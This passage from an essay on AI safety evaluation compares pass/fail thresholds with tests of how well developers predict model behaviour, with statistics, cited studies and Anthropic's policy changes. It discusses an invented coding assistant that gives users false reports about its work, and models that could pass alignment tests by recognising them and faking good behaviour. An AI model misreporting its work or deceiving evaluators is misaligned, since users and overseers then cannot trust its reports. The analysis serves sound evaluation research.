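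A limit is harder for outsiders to check when it is a description such as "significantly help", because they must judge whether the tests support the conclusion. Painter worries that companies will publish detailed evaluations that hardly anyone with the right expertise reads. He wants reviewers to ask whether a company explored what its model could do or gave it harder and harder tasks until it began to fail. Only the second approach supports a claim about the upper limit of the model's ability.

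Supporters of thresholds can also point out that a developer has to decide whether to release a model however rich its theory of the model is, and that a threshold makes the basis for that decision explicit. The developer may have to decide before anyone understands the model. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies and joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on the company's own policy. If Anthropic had waited for a settled theory, it would have had to either release the model without the safeguards or withhold it during those months.

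OpenAI could let only some people use Astra's advanced cyber abilities, so release is less of a yes-or-no decision than this suggests. But OpenAI still had to decide whether to give each group access, so staged release mostly means that a developer needs several thresholds.

Another argument against Deming's method is that someone with a theory can nearly always revise it to excuse a bad result. The team that predicted 0.1% false reports and saw 3% might conclude that its training method works only on short tasks. If the next result is also bad, it can add that the method works only in some programming languages. Each revision might be correct, and the team might feel that it was learning, while the assistant kept giving users false reports. The 5% limit stays the same however good the team's explanation is.

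Companies can revise thresholds too, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done. But if a threshold is public, outsiders can see that it has changed and ask why, whereas a team may revise its theory without outsiders knowing.

Thresholds also let people agree on a policy when they disagree about the future. As Painter notes, many arguments about AI safety depend on how soon dangerous abilities will arrive. Someone who thinks they are decades away can accept an if-then commitment because they expect it to require nothing until then. Someone who expects them next year can accept the same commitment because they expect it to take effect soon. Neither has to convince the other, because the policy doesn't depend on a shared forecast. In practice, the sceptic still has to accept the tests, and any safeguards that the developer adopts because the tests were inconclusive.

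### How a limit makes a company do the work

A threshold can also lead a company to build safeguards before it needs them. Painter observed that company leaders tend to see the teams that make models more capable as the core of the business, and safety as worthwhile but separate. With an if-then commitment, they can see that unfinished safety work could hold up the next model. In his experience, companies with such commitments hire more people for security and safety than they otherwise would. He advises companies on writing these policies, so he has seen many of them closely, but he also has a stake in their success.

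Karnofsky has given the most detailed account from inside a company. He believes Anthropic's models are much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons than they would have been without something like the ASL-3 standard. The company's researchers prioritized developing classifiers, automated filters that detect dangerous exchanges, largely because the policy required robustness to jailbreaks.

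Once the filters were invented, engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap and fast. Other staff dealt with complaints when the filters blocked harmless requests, decided which customers could have exemptions, and made sure partner companies offering the models ran the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a common standard, only some of them would have done their part, and the defence would have been weak. Anthropic also wrote a report explaining why it met the standard. When someone later proposed loosening a protection, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update.

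This is one insider's testimony, and nobody can observe how the same company would have acted without the policy. Karnofsky's account is more credible because he is candid about the policy's failures. He isn't sure that resistance to this kind of jailbreak was worth so much effort. The security half of ASL-3 worked less well, because people disagreed about what it required. One reading was achievable but not very ambitious, and the more ambitious reading was out of reach.

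He thought the next level did harm. He saw no way for Anthropic to protect its models against attacks by states in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He opposed such a pause and felt that the approaching requirement was distorting the company's assessment of risk. He concluded that a public goal drives useful work when it is ambitious but achievable.

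That conclusion creates a problem for thresholds. Anthropic had worked out its requirements by asking what would keep the risk low, but it may be that no company can meet them in time. If developers promise only what they can achieve, they will do a lot of useful work to keep their promises, but keeping them will no longer show that the risk is low. That is acceptable to someone who mainly wants better safeguards, but not to someone who wants thresholds to stop dangerous models, because a model should be stopped when its developer can't meet the requirements for keeping the risk low.

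Thresholds also burden developers and users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would prevent some agencies and businesses from using them to fix their own weaknesses. The burden may be heavier for smaller companies. Painter described a conversation about start-ups with fewer than 30 employees, which might have to stop their research and put everyone to work on security.

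### Neyman and Pearson against Fisher

The statistical argument for thresholds goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In a 1933 paper, they looked for rules of action such that people who followed them would seldom be wrong in the long run, rather than for a way to know whether each particular hypothesis was true. A pass/fail test can err by passing a model that is worse than the limit or by failing one that is better. In Neyman and Pearson's method, the test's designer first decides how often to tolerate the more serious error, then looks for the rule that makes the other error as rare as possible.

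The coding assistant's developer tolerates a false-report rate of 5%. If the pass mark were 50 or fewer false reports in 1,000 tasks, a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass about half the time. To keep that chance to 5% or less, the developer must lower the pass mark to 38. A model with a true rate of 3% would then fail about 6% of the time, which the developer may consider acceptable.

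With only 100 tasks, the developer would have to allow at most one false report to give the same protection, and a model with a true rate of 3% would fail much more often, about four times in five. The developer can work this out before running the test, without knowing why the assistant gives false reports.

Ronald Fisher, who had developed much of modern statistics, objected in 1955 to treating scientific tests in this way. He approved of acceptance procedures where they were appropriate. He supposed that the Royal Navy used them to test its supplies, and wrote that he was thankful for them whenever he travelled by air. But he thought scientific research was a different activity. The navy receives one consignment after another, so its long-run error rate describes actual tests, whereas a scientist often has a single experiment and can only imagine the endless repetitions. Nor can a scientist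 work out how much harm an error would do, because nobody can foresee how other people will use the finding. Fisher regarded scientific conclusions as provisional, and as part of an attempt to understand the experiment.

Neyman and Pearson's guarantee doesn't require identical repetitions, so it can apply to AI gates despite Fisher's point about repetition. A developer releases only a few models a year, and each is different, but if every test in a varied series passes an unacceptable model at most 5% of the time, then in the long run at most 5% of the unacceptable models will get through. A regulator overseeing many developers could reasonably want that guarantee, as long as each test measures what it is supposed to.

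The rest of Fisher's objection doesn't count against using a pass/fail threshold to make decisions, but it does count against treating a pass as a scientific finding.

### The rule of three

For the most serious failures, a developer may want to see none at all during testing. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, because a rare failure may simply not have occurred yet. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and one trial doesn't affect another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the developer needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 0.05:

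(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure (29,956 by the exact formula). If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total for the same claim.

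Such a strict test will also stop some good models. A model that fails once in 100,000 trials has a failure rate one-tenth of the limit, but it still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. The developer can reduce that risk by planning a longer test that allows a few failures.

A computer can put 30,000 questions to a model and grade the answers fairly cheaply, but nobody can run 30,000 trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help. This is one reason policies on weapons rely on showing that a model lacks the necessary ability. If the model can't guide a novice through the work even when experts try hard to make it succeed, evaluators don't need to estimate how often it would do so for an attacker. Once a model does have the ability, the developer has to show that its safeguards rarely fail, and the limited number of trials becomes a serious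 constraint.

The 30,000 trials also have to resemble the model's actual use. If evaluators draw them all from ordinary requests, a clean record puts an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, but not on the rate when someone spends a week looking for a jailbreak. A low rate can also mean many failures. A model that handles 10 million tasks a day and fails on just under one in 10,000 would stay within the limit and still fail nearly 1,000 times a day.

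## The case for testing predictions

No set of trials can cover everything users will do, so advocates of prediction want to know how well evaluators understand the way a model's behaviour changes between tested and untested conditions. They would find out by asking evaluators to forecast results they haven't seen.

### Chan's prediction evaluations

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, by Alan Chan of the governance institute GovAI, turns this idea into a procedure. Chan reasons that someone who can't predict how a model will do on a second set of tests probably can't predict how it will behave in the world either.

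His main example is an imagined licensing system in which developers need a regulator's approval to release high-risk models. The developer submits a model and its own test results. The regulator builds a second set of tests of the same general kind, but with more varied inputs. If the first set measured help with certain chemical weapons, for instance, the second might cover different ones. The regulator describes the new tests in detail to the developer's staff, who predict whether the model will succeed on each one while working in a monitored setting where they can't run the tests. Someone then runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

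The regulator could make the task harder by limiting the staff's time, computing power or contact with the model, or by giving them only a rough description of the tests. Chan warns against limits so strict that nobody could predict the behaviour of even a well-understood model.

Chan treats accuracy near 50% on yes/no questions as a sign of poor understanding. That standard is too easy when one answer is much more common. If the model succeeds on 90% of the tests, someone who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time. Chan also suggests a better standard, comparing the developer's predictions with those of a reference group of experts who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A developer that can't beat this group has apparently learned little from its own tests.

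If a developer predicts poorly, the regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring once the model is in use, or block release or further training until the predictions improve. For example, the regulator could ask for the invented coding assistant to be tested on other kinds of task because the forecast of 0.1% was wrong, even though the assistant had passed.

### How to score a forecast

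A yes/no prediction doesn't distinguish "probably" from "almost certainly", so asking for probabilities is better. Evaluators can score them with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the score is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An alternative is the log score, which is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both, and evaluators average them over many forecasts.

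Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, forecast whether the coding assistant will pass its test. Ana thinks it 90% likely and Ben 60%.

| | Brier score if it passes | Log score if it passes | Brier score if it fails | Log score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (90%) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| Ben (60%) | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

The assistant passes, so Ana scores better than Ben, but one pass is weak evidence that she understands the assistant better. Someone who always gives a pass a probability of 100% would have beaten them both, but would get an infinitely bad log score the first time a model failed.

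Under both the Brier and log scores, evaluators get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call such rules "strictly proper". For example, if an evaluator believes the chance of an event is *q* but reports *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* = *q*.

The two rules differ in how much they reveal about rare failures. Suppose half of the assistant's 1,000 tasks were short and half long, and it gave 5 false reports on the short tasks and 25 on the long ones. Ana copied the previous model's rate and forecast a 3% chance of a false report on every task. Ben theorised that long tasks cause false reports, so he forecast 1% for short tasks and 5% for long ones. Both expected 30 false reports in total, but only Ben correctly predicted how many would come from each type of task.

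The average Brier scores barely differ, at 0.0291 for Ana and 0.0287 for Ben, because most tasks go well whatever anyone predicts. The average log scores are also close, at 0.135 and 0.127, but the difference accumulates. Over 1,000 tasks, Ben's forecasts made the observed results about 1,800 times as probable as Ana's did.

Chan points out that underestimating a model's dangerous abilities may be worse than overestimating them, so a regulator might want to punish underestimates more heavily. Evaluators could then improve their expected scores by exaggerating the risk. If the regulator tripled the Brier penalty whenever a failure occurred, an evaluator who believed the chance of failure was 10% would do best to report 25%. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind the forecasts, or looking for evaluators who consistently overestimate. Keeping the score neutral and putting the extra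 caution into the release threshold seems simpler, since someone has to weigh the two kinds of error there anyway.

### Turner's stricter test

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a much stricter test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before choosing one. Turner wanted developers to predict these probabilities, without running the model, for a varied set of prompts supplied by the government. They could use another AI system to help only if they could predict its outputs equally well. They would not be allowed to deploy the model if their average error in log probabilities exceeded a fixed tolerance. He also suggested applying the test at regular checkpoints during training.

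Turner argued that developers would probably have to understand a model very well to predict its behaviour in such detail. The test also didn't require knowing which dangerous ability to look for. Companies would profit from learning to predict their models and from building more predictable ones, so commercial pressure would support safety research.

He accepted that the test might be impossible to pass. Passing it even for a toy model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters would probably take serious effort. Frontier training would stop for a long time, which he thought was good, though he worried that the pause might be too long. As one remedy, he considered starting with a looser tolerance and tightening it over the years.

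Turner first presented the test as sufficient for deploying a powerful model. In June 2023 he withdrew that claim and wrote that powerful models should probably be banned indefinitely, with prediction tests as an additional tool. He later withdrew his endorsement of the whole proposal. By then he no longer believed that pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) would produce a model that pretends to share its developer's goals. He therefore no longer thought pretraining a sufficiently large model was inherently dangerous.

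So Turner changed his mind about the danger, but his reason does not settle whether predicting a model shows that someone understands it. Separately, much of the precision the proposal demands has little to do with safety. A developer might not know whether a model will write "big" or "large" and still know that it will refuse to help with a weapon. Another safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, objects that successful predictions of ordinary behaviour may not extend to rare or concealed failures, and a good average does not rule this out.

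### From "no change" to a causal account

Some theories are much more reliable than others when conditions change.

The weakest prediction is that the rate will stay as it was. It requires no understanding, yet it is often hard to beat. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked language models to forecast the progress of AI training runs. Across its data sources, no forecaster did better than assuming that the last value would persist. When a run had stopped improving, the language models tended to forecast gains that did not occur.

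A more sophisticated theory should therefore have to predict more accurately than an assumption of "no change". *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to predict, before training, how training data will alter a model's behaviour. In one experiment, training on harmless-looking instructions raised the rate of unsafe answers from the open model Qwen3-14B from 40.75% to 44.85%. The method had predicted 52.10%. It correctly anticipated a rise, which is a useful warning, but its estimate was off by 7.25 percentage points, while a prediction of no change would have been off by only 4.10.

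In *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026), researchers forecast which brands a language model would mention and fixed those forecasts before collecting the answers. The main trials applied a pass/fail threshold to a theory of the model's behaviour instead of to the model itself. Under the rules, the chosen predictor passed only if it beat three simple alternatives on both the Brier and log scores.

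A statistical regularity is a stronger kind of theory. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembled the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying patterns accounted for most of the variation. Evaluators can therefore estimate a model's missing scores from the ones it already has. The method is unreliable for a model whose mix of strengths is unlike any other in the data, and a developer that has just changed its training methods may well have such a model.

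The strongest kind of account is causal. It identifies what produces a behaviour and so predicts what will happen when someone changes the cause. Ben's forecasts fitted the results, but the long tasks may also have involved an unfamiliar programming language. Splitting a long task into short ones should reduce false reports if length is the cause, but not if the language is. Ben can find out by trying it, whereas running another 1,000 tasks of the same kind would leave the cause unclear.

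Some researchers look for causes inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of their work, notes that the mechanism behind an ability may form during training before the ability shows up in behaviour. Where that happens, monitoring the mechanism could give an earlier warning than any behavioural test.

### General Scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed theory of why models succeed at some questions and fail at others. The theory is meant to predict individual answers, which a benchmark average can't do. A model that scores 79.8% on a mathematics test gets about a fifth of the questions wrong, but the score doesn't show which ones.

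They began by rating each question's demands on 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved without her knowing might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

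Rubrics define each level and give three examples of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated with the consensus of five people at 0.86 on average.

The ratings showed that some benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning was also considerably demanding on most of the other scales. A model could therefore do badly because it lacked knowledge, and an evaluator who saw only the score might conclude that the model reasons poorly.

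The next step is to draw a model's ability profile. To measure knowledge of natural science, for instance, the researchers kept only questions on which no other demand was rated higher than that one. They plotted the share the model got right at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

where *d* is the level of demand, *a* sets the steepness of the curve and *θ* is the model's ability. When *d* equals *θ*, the model has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

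Unlike an average score, this number doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each difficulty level would be the same.

Comparing a model's profile with a question's demands gives a prediction and a reason for it. In an example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its second ability is too low. For their actual forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, which combines many decision trees, for each of 15 language models. Each forest turned the 19 ratings into a probability of success.

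They compared these forecasts with those of two black-box predictors that worked from the question's text. One used numerical representations of the words, and the other was a smaller Llama model they fine-tuned for the purpose. The main measure is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The figures in brackets are calibration errors, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual success rates.

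| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word representations | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the demand ratings did. On new benchmarks, the ratings separated them better, while the predictor based on word representations did no better than guessing. As Deming would have expected, the theories were hard to tell apart until the researchers applied them to new conditions.

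The method worked less well for the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, discrimination fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of varied questions, including ones hard enough to make the best models fail. They propose a second set of rubrics to extend the scales to 10 and beyond. That extension would matter even more for current frontier models, which are far more capable than o1.

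Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal, but their forecasting tests don't fully establish this, because they compare existing questions that differ in many ways at once. A more direct test would be to rewrite a question to raise one demand, keep the others the same, and see whether success falls as much as the model's profile implies.

*Nature* published a version of the work in April 2026. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, named after the set of rated questions, the method predicts how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will perform on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions in the 2025 version correctly, so always predicting that it would succeed would have been 71% accurate on those questions.

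*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) adapts the approach to decisions about where to use AI at work. Extending the approach to propensities is more important for safety.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* takes a first step towards a predictive theory of model behaviour. More ability always improves a model's chance of getting an answer right, but a model can have too much or too little of a trait such as willingness to take risks. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, but a very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. The paper therefore models the chance of success as a rising curve multiplied by a falling one, so that it is high only when the trait is within an "ideal band".

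Adding traits to the demand ratings improved discrimination on unseen benchmarks by an average of 0.019 across 12 models, but did not clearly improve it on familiar benchmarks. The gain is small, and the predicted outcome was whether a model answered correctly, which is quite different from whether it will disable its own monitoring.

### More tests or better predictions

Chan has doubts about his own proposal. An evaluator who isn't sure how well test results generalise could run more tests without predicting anything. If the model behaved safely in those too, the developer might be justified in trusting it even if some results had been surprising. Chan also thinks regulators may not need to measure the accuracy of predictions more than once, because it may not vary much between developers or models (everyone might predict badly, for example).

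A theory can make each test more informative, although running more tests is often the right choice when they are cheap. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) found this benefit with AI coding agents, for which a full benchmark of 500 tasks can cost hundreds of dollars per agent. The raw success rate on 25 random tasks missed the full result by an average of 7.0 percentage points. A statistical model that accounted for each task's difficulty reduced the error to 4.8 points, and using that model to choose the tasks reduced it to 3.2. The savings would matter much more for laboratory trials with human novices, but evaluators would first need comparable data on how difficult the trials are.

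Evaluators also cannot test conditions that nobody has thought of. They can make tests more realistic, as Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did by using an unreleased model to replay past conversations, but they still need a reason to think future users will resemble past ones.

Chan also asked how feasible it is to predict results without running the model. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions of experiments from published papers, with dataset names and results removed, and asked them to predict the scores. On papers from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 missed by an average of 14.6 points on a 100-point scale. Always guessing the average score would have missed by 23.0 points, and most of the other predictors did only slightly better. On a smaller set, human experts missed by 19.6 points and GPT-5 by 13.6. Prediction from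 a description is therefore possible, but an error of 14 points is far too large to show whether a 3% rate of false reports will stay below 5%.

A public contest has since tested how much seeing a few of an AI system's results helps to predict others. In AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, run by a Stanford laboratory, entrants wrote programs to predict whether AI systems would answer questions from hidden benchmarks correctly. The programs made predictions before seeing any of a system's graded answers, and again after seeing up to 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of them. A program that always predicted 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better.

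*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) describes an entry that asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate each system's accuracy from its name, a few public facts and some sample questions. In trial runs, these estimates lowered the Brier score before the first graded answer to 0.199. On public benchmarks, they were about as accurate as estimates based on four to eight of the system's own answers. In simulations, the starting estimate made almost no difference after about seven answers.

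Nearly all of this skill came from the system's name. When Claude saw the name and the sample questions, it picked the better of two systems 81.7% of the time, and the full description raised this only to 82.0%. A forecaster can thus do well by knowing a system's reputation, without understanding why it succeeds or fails. Chan's reference group can allow for this if its members know the model's name and its developer's record. The developer would then have to show that it had learned something from its own tests beyond what the group already knew.

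Reputation also helped less with newer benchmarks. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, Claude ordered only 2 percentage points more pairs of systems correctly than a rule of always picking the more recently released system, and that difference could be due to chance.

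## What a passed test still shows when models are tuned to it or outgrow it

A pass is evidence that a model is safe only if an unsafe model would probably have failed. Developers can weaken that evidence by revising a model until it passes, and a model can become so capable that the test no longer shows the limits of its ability. A developer can keep using a threshold after the test has stopped separating safe models from unsafe ones. Someone who also predicts how the model will behave is more likely to notice, because the predictions will start to fail on new tests.

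### Revising a model until it passes

In 2025 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticised the system card for Claude 4, which included a pilot assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic had run the same tests on many checkpoints and used the results to guide training. Nostalgebraist suspected that the company's unstated rule was to keep training until a checkpoint passed most of the tests and then release it. Any model released under that rule will have passed most of the tests, so readers learn little about the model from its passing.

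A bad model could pass the tests if it had learned to behave well only in the situations they cover, or if it recognised them and behaved well in order to be released. Nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was deceiving anyone, but hardly any of that confidence came from the system card. A company that had unknowingly trained a deceptive model could have published much the same document.

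A bad model can pass by luck alone. Suppose each bad checkpoint has a 20% chance of passing. If a developer tests ten of them and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

To see how much this weakens the evidence, suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer's training method produces only bad checkpoints and a 90% chance that it produces only good ones, which pass 95% of the time.

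| What the developer reports | Chance that the method is bad |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| It tested one checkpoint, which passed | 2.3% |
| It tested ten and found at least one that passed | 9.0% |
| It then gave one of those that passed a fresh test, which it also passed | 2.0% |

Getting at least one pass in ten attempts is almost worthless as evidence, because a bad method would produce one nearly as often as a good method. The developer can recover much of the lost evidence by publishing the failures too. If only two of the ten checkpoints passed, the method is almost certainly bad, because a good one would usually produce nine or ten passes.

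In practice, checkpoints from one training run are not independent, because they share most of their history. If they all passed or failed together, testing ten would carry no more risk of a lucky pass than testing one. But developers also change the training when a model fails. If the change removes the cause of the failure, the later pass reflects a real improvement. But if the model learns only how to handle the tested situations, it may pass every time, and a fresh test of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

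Two of the alignment assessment's co-authors replied that nostalgebraist had misdescribed their work. They said they had spent much of their time inventing new prompts and attacks in response to what they found, rather than relying on a fixed set of tests. They added that Anthropic had done little training against the assessment beyond routine work such as teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. When the company had used a lot of information from one test in training, the assessors gave more attention to others. One co-author conceded that adaptive testing does not remove the problem, because a developer could still keep training until its best investigators stopped finding anything.

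The co-authors also said they had not written a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One had felt nervous while writing the assessment and wanted readers to be able to decide whether they should be nervous too. That co-author's main reason for believing Claude Opus 4 was not faking good behaviour was that it couldn't do so without leaving signs in its written reasoning. The other argued that a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some point in its development, and the assessors had looked at early checkpoints and similar older models.

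These replies answer the charge about Claude 4 fairly well. The argument from early checkpoints is good because it uses the results that a "keep going until it passes" rule would discard. The replies are less reassuring about later models. An argument from lack of ability stops holding as models improve, and one co-author agreed that the methods would not be enough for a model that could hide its intentions well. The argument from early checkpoints also depends on bad tendencies developing gradually. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

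By then Anthropic was giving a passed alignment assessment a modest role. The August report offers four arguments that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, one of which is the alignment assessment. The others draw on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, and the particular training the models received.

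Nostalgebraist wanted developers to hold some tests back and use them rarely, ideally once, after all other work was done. Even then, a developer whose model fails a held-back test will presumably try to fix the problem, and from that point on the test influences the training.

The developer can learn more from a held-back test by forecasting the result. Suppose the team retrains the invented coding assistant, and false reports on the familiar tasks fall from 3% to 0.2%. The team predicts 0.2% on the held-back tasks too, but gets 2.5%. The assistant still passes because the limit is 5%. The failed prediction suggests that the team has mostly taught the assistant to handle the familiar tasks, which the team could not have learned from the pass alone.

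### When a test can no longer show a limit

Tests of dangerous capabilities raise a different problem, because a low score is the reassuring result. Once a model completes nearly every task in a test, evaluators know that its ability is at least that high, but not how much higher.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, described how far models had outgrown its tests by early 2026. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval extended up to 60 hours. The model succeeded at more than 80% of METR's tasks, and leading models could reliably do all but a dozen or so.

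To find the length at which success falls to one half, evaluators need many tasks that the model often fails. With so few left, a model with a horizon of 12 hours and one with a horizon of 60 could produce similar results. Evaluators can't show that a model falls below a threshold of a week's unaided work if the interval for its horizon extends to a week and a half.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 saturated the tests Anthropic had used to clear earlier models. According to Chan, Anthropic judged that the model was still below the threshold based on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said it couldn't fully automate such a job.

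The survey is evidence, since the respondents knew the job and the model and may have judged better than a benchmark could. But the 16 respondents were colleagues who shared much of their information, so their opinions were not independent. A "yes" would also have been expensive for the company. Outsiders could not repeat the survey, and Chan thought they might understandably distrust it.

Evaluators can write harder tests, but longer tasks cost more. Chan estimated that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the work of designing the tasks. Models might also master the new tests before the tests were finished. At the current rate of progress, he expected that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

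Saturation also makes forecasting harder, as Zhou and colleagues found with OpenAI's o1. But a forecaster can say how uncertain the estimate has become, while a developer using a threshold still has to decide whether the model is above or below it.

Chan added that people searching for better tests assume that the right answer will be reassuring. If a model has a dangerous ability, no accurate test will show otherwise. The developer then has to rely on safeguards or stop.

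### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic (2026) replaced version 2.2 in February, it wrote that it had expected models to cross its thresholds at identifiable moments. Instead, some models had clearly approached a threshold, but nobody could establish whether they had passed it. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models knew enough to pass most of the tests staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But answering virology questions correctly doesn't show that a model can get a novice through weeks of laboratory work, so the company couldn't argue strongly that the risk was high either. The laboratory trial it supported was inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

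A trial published that month shows why laboratory evidence can leave the question open. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

"No significant difference" is a weaker finding than "no difference", though someone looking for a pass mark might read this as a pass. In a hypothetical trial with 75 people in each group, 10% would succeed without a model and 20% with one. That doubling could matter a great deal if the task were making a weapon, but a standard test at the 5% level would miss it more often than not.

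The trial by Hong and colleagues is more useful as a study than as a check. It counts against the theory that models with high scores on quick knowledge tests would greatly help novices in the laboratory. We can infer much less from the result about the models of late 2026, but it remains evidence about how well one kind of test predicts another.

Anthropic could still apply stricter safeguards as a precaution. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and "we cannot rule it out" was a weak argument for doing so. Karnofsky came to think it had been a mistake to imagine that a company would cross a single threshold early enough to prevent serious risk, yet late enough for the evidence to convince everyone else.

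*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an online essay, proposes adding warning levels before the final threshold. With only one threshold, evaluators can point to anything the model still can't do as a reason to say it hasn't crossed. If a developer commits to earlier levels too, partial evidence becomes a reason to tighten safeguards, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why. This would help with the bias, although people would still have to judge whether a model had reached each level.

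### What replaced the old commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Many of the more demanding safeguards, including security against theft by most state-backed attackers, became recommendations to the industry.

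The company's main reasons were that less careful developers would set the pace if it paused alone, and that the old policy seemed to require some safeguards that no single company could implement.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, staff describe how someone could cause a catastrophe with the models, the evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, and the safeguards in place. They estimate the remaining risk and explain why they think the benefits justify it. They must acknowledge a high risk even if rival models make Anthropic's contribution to it small. If that comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

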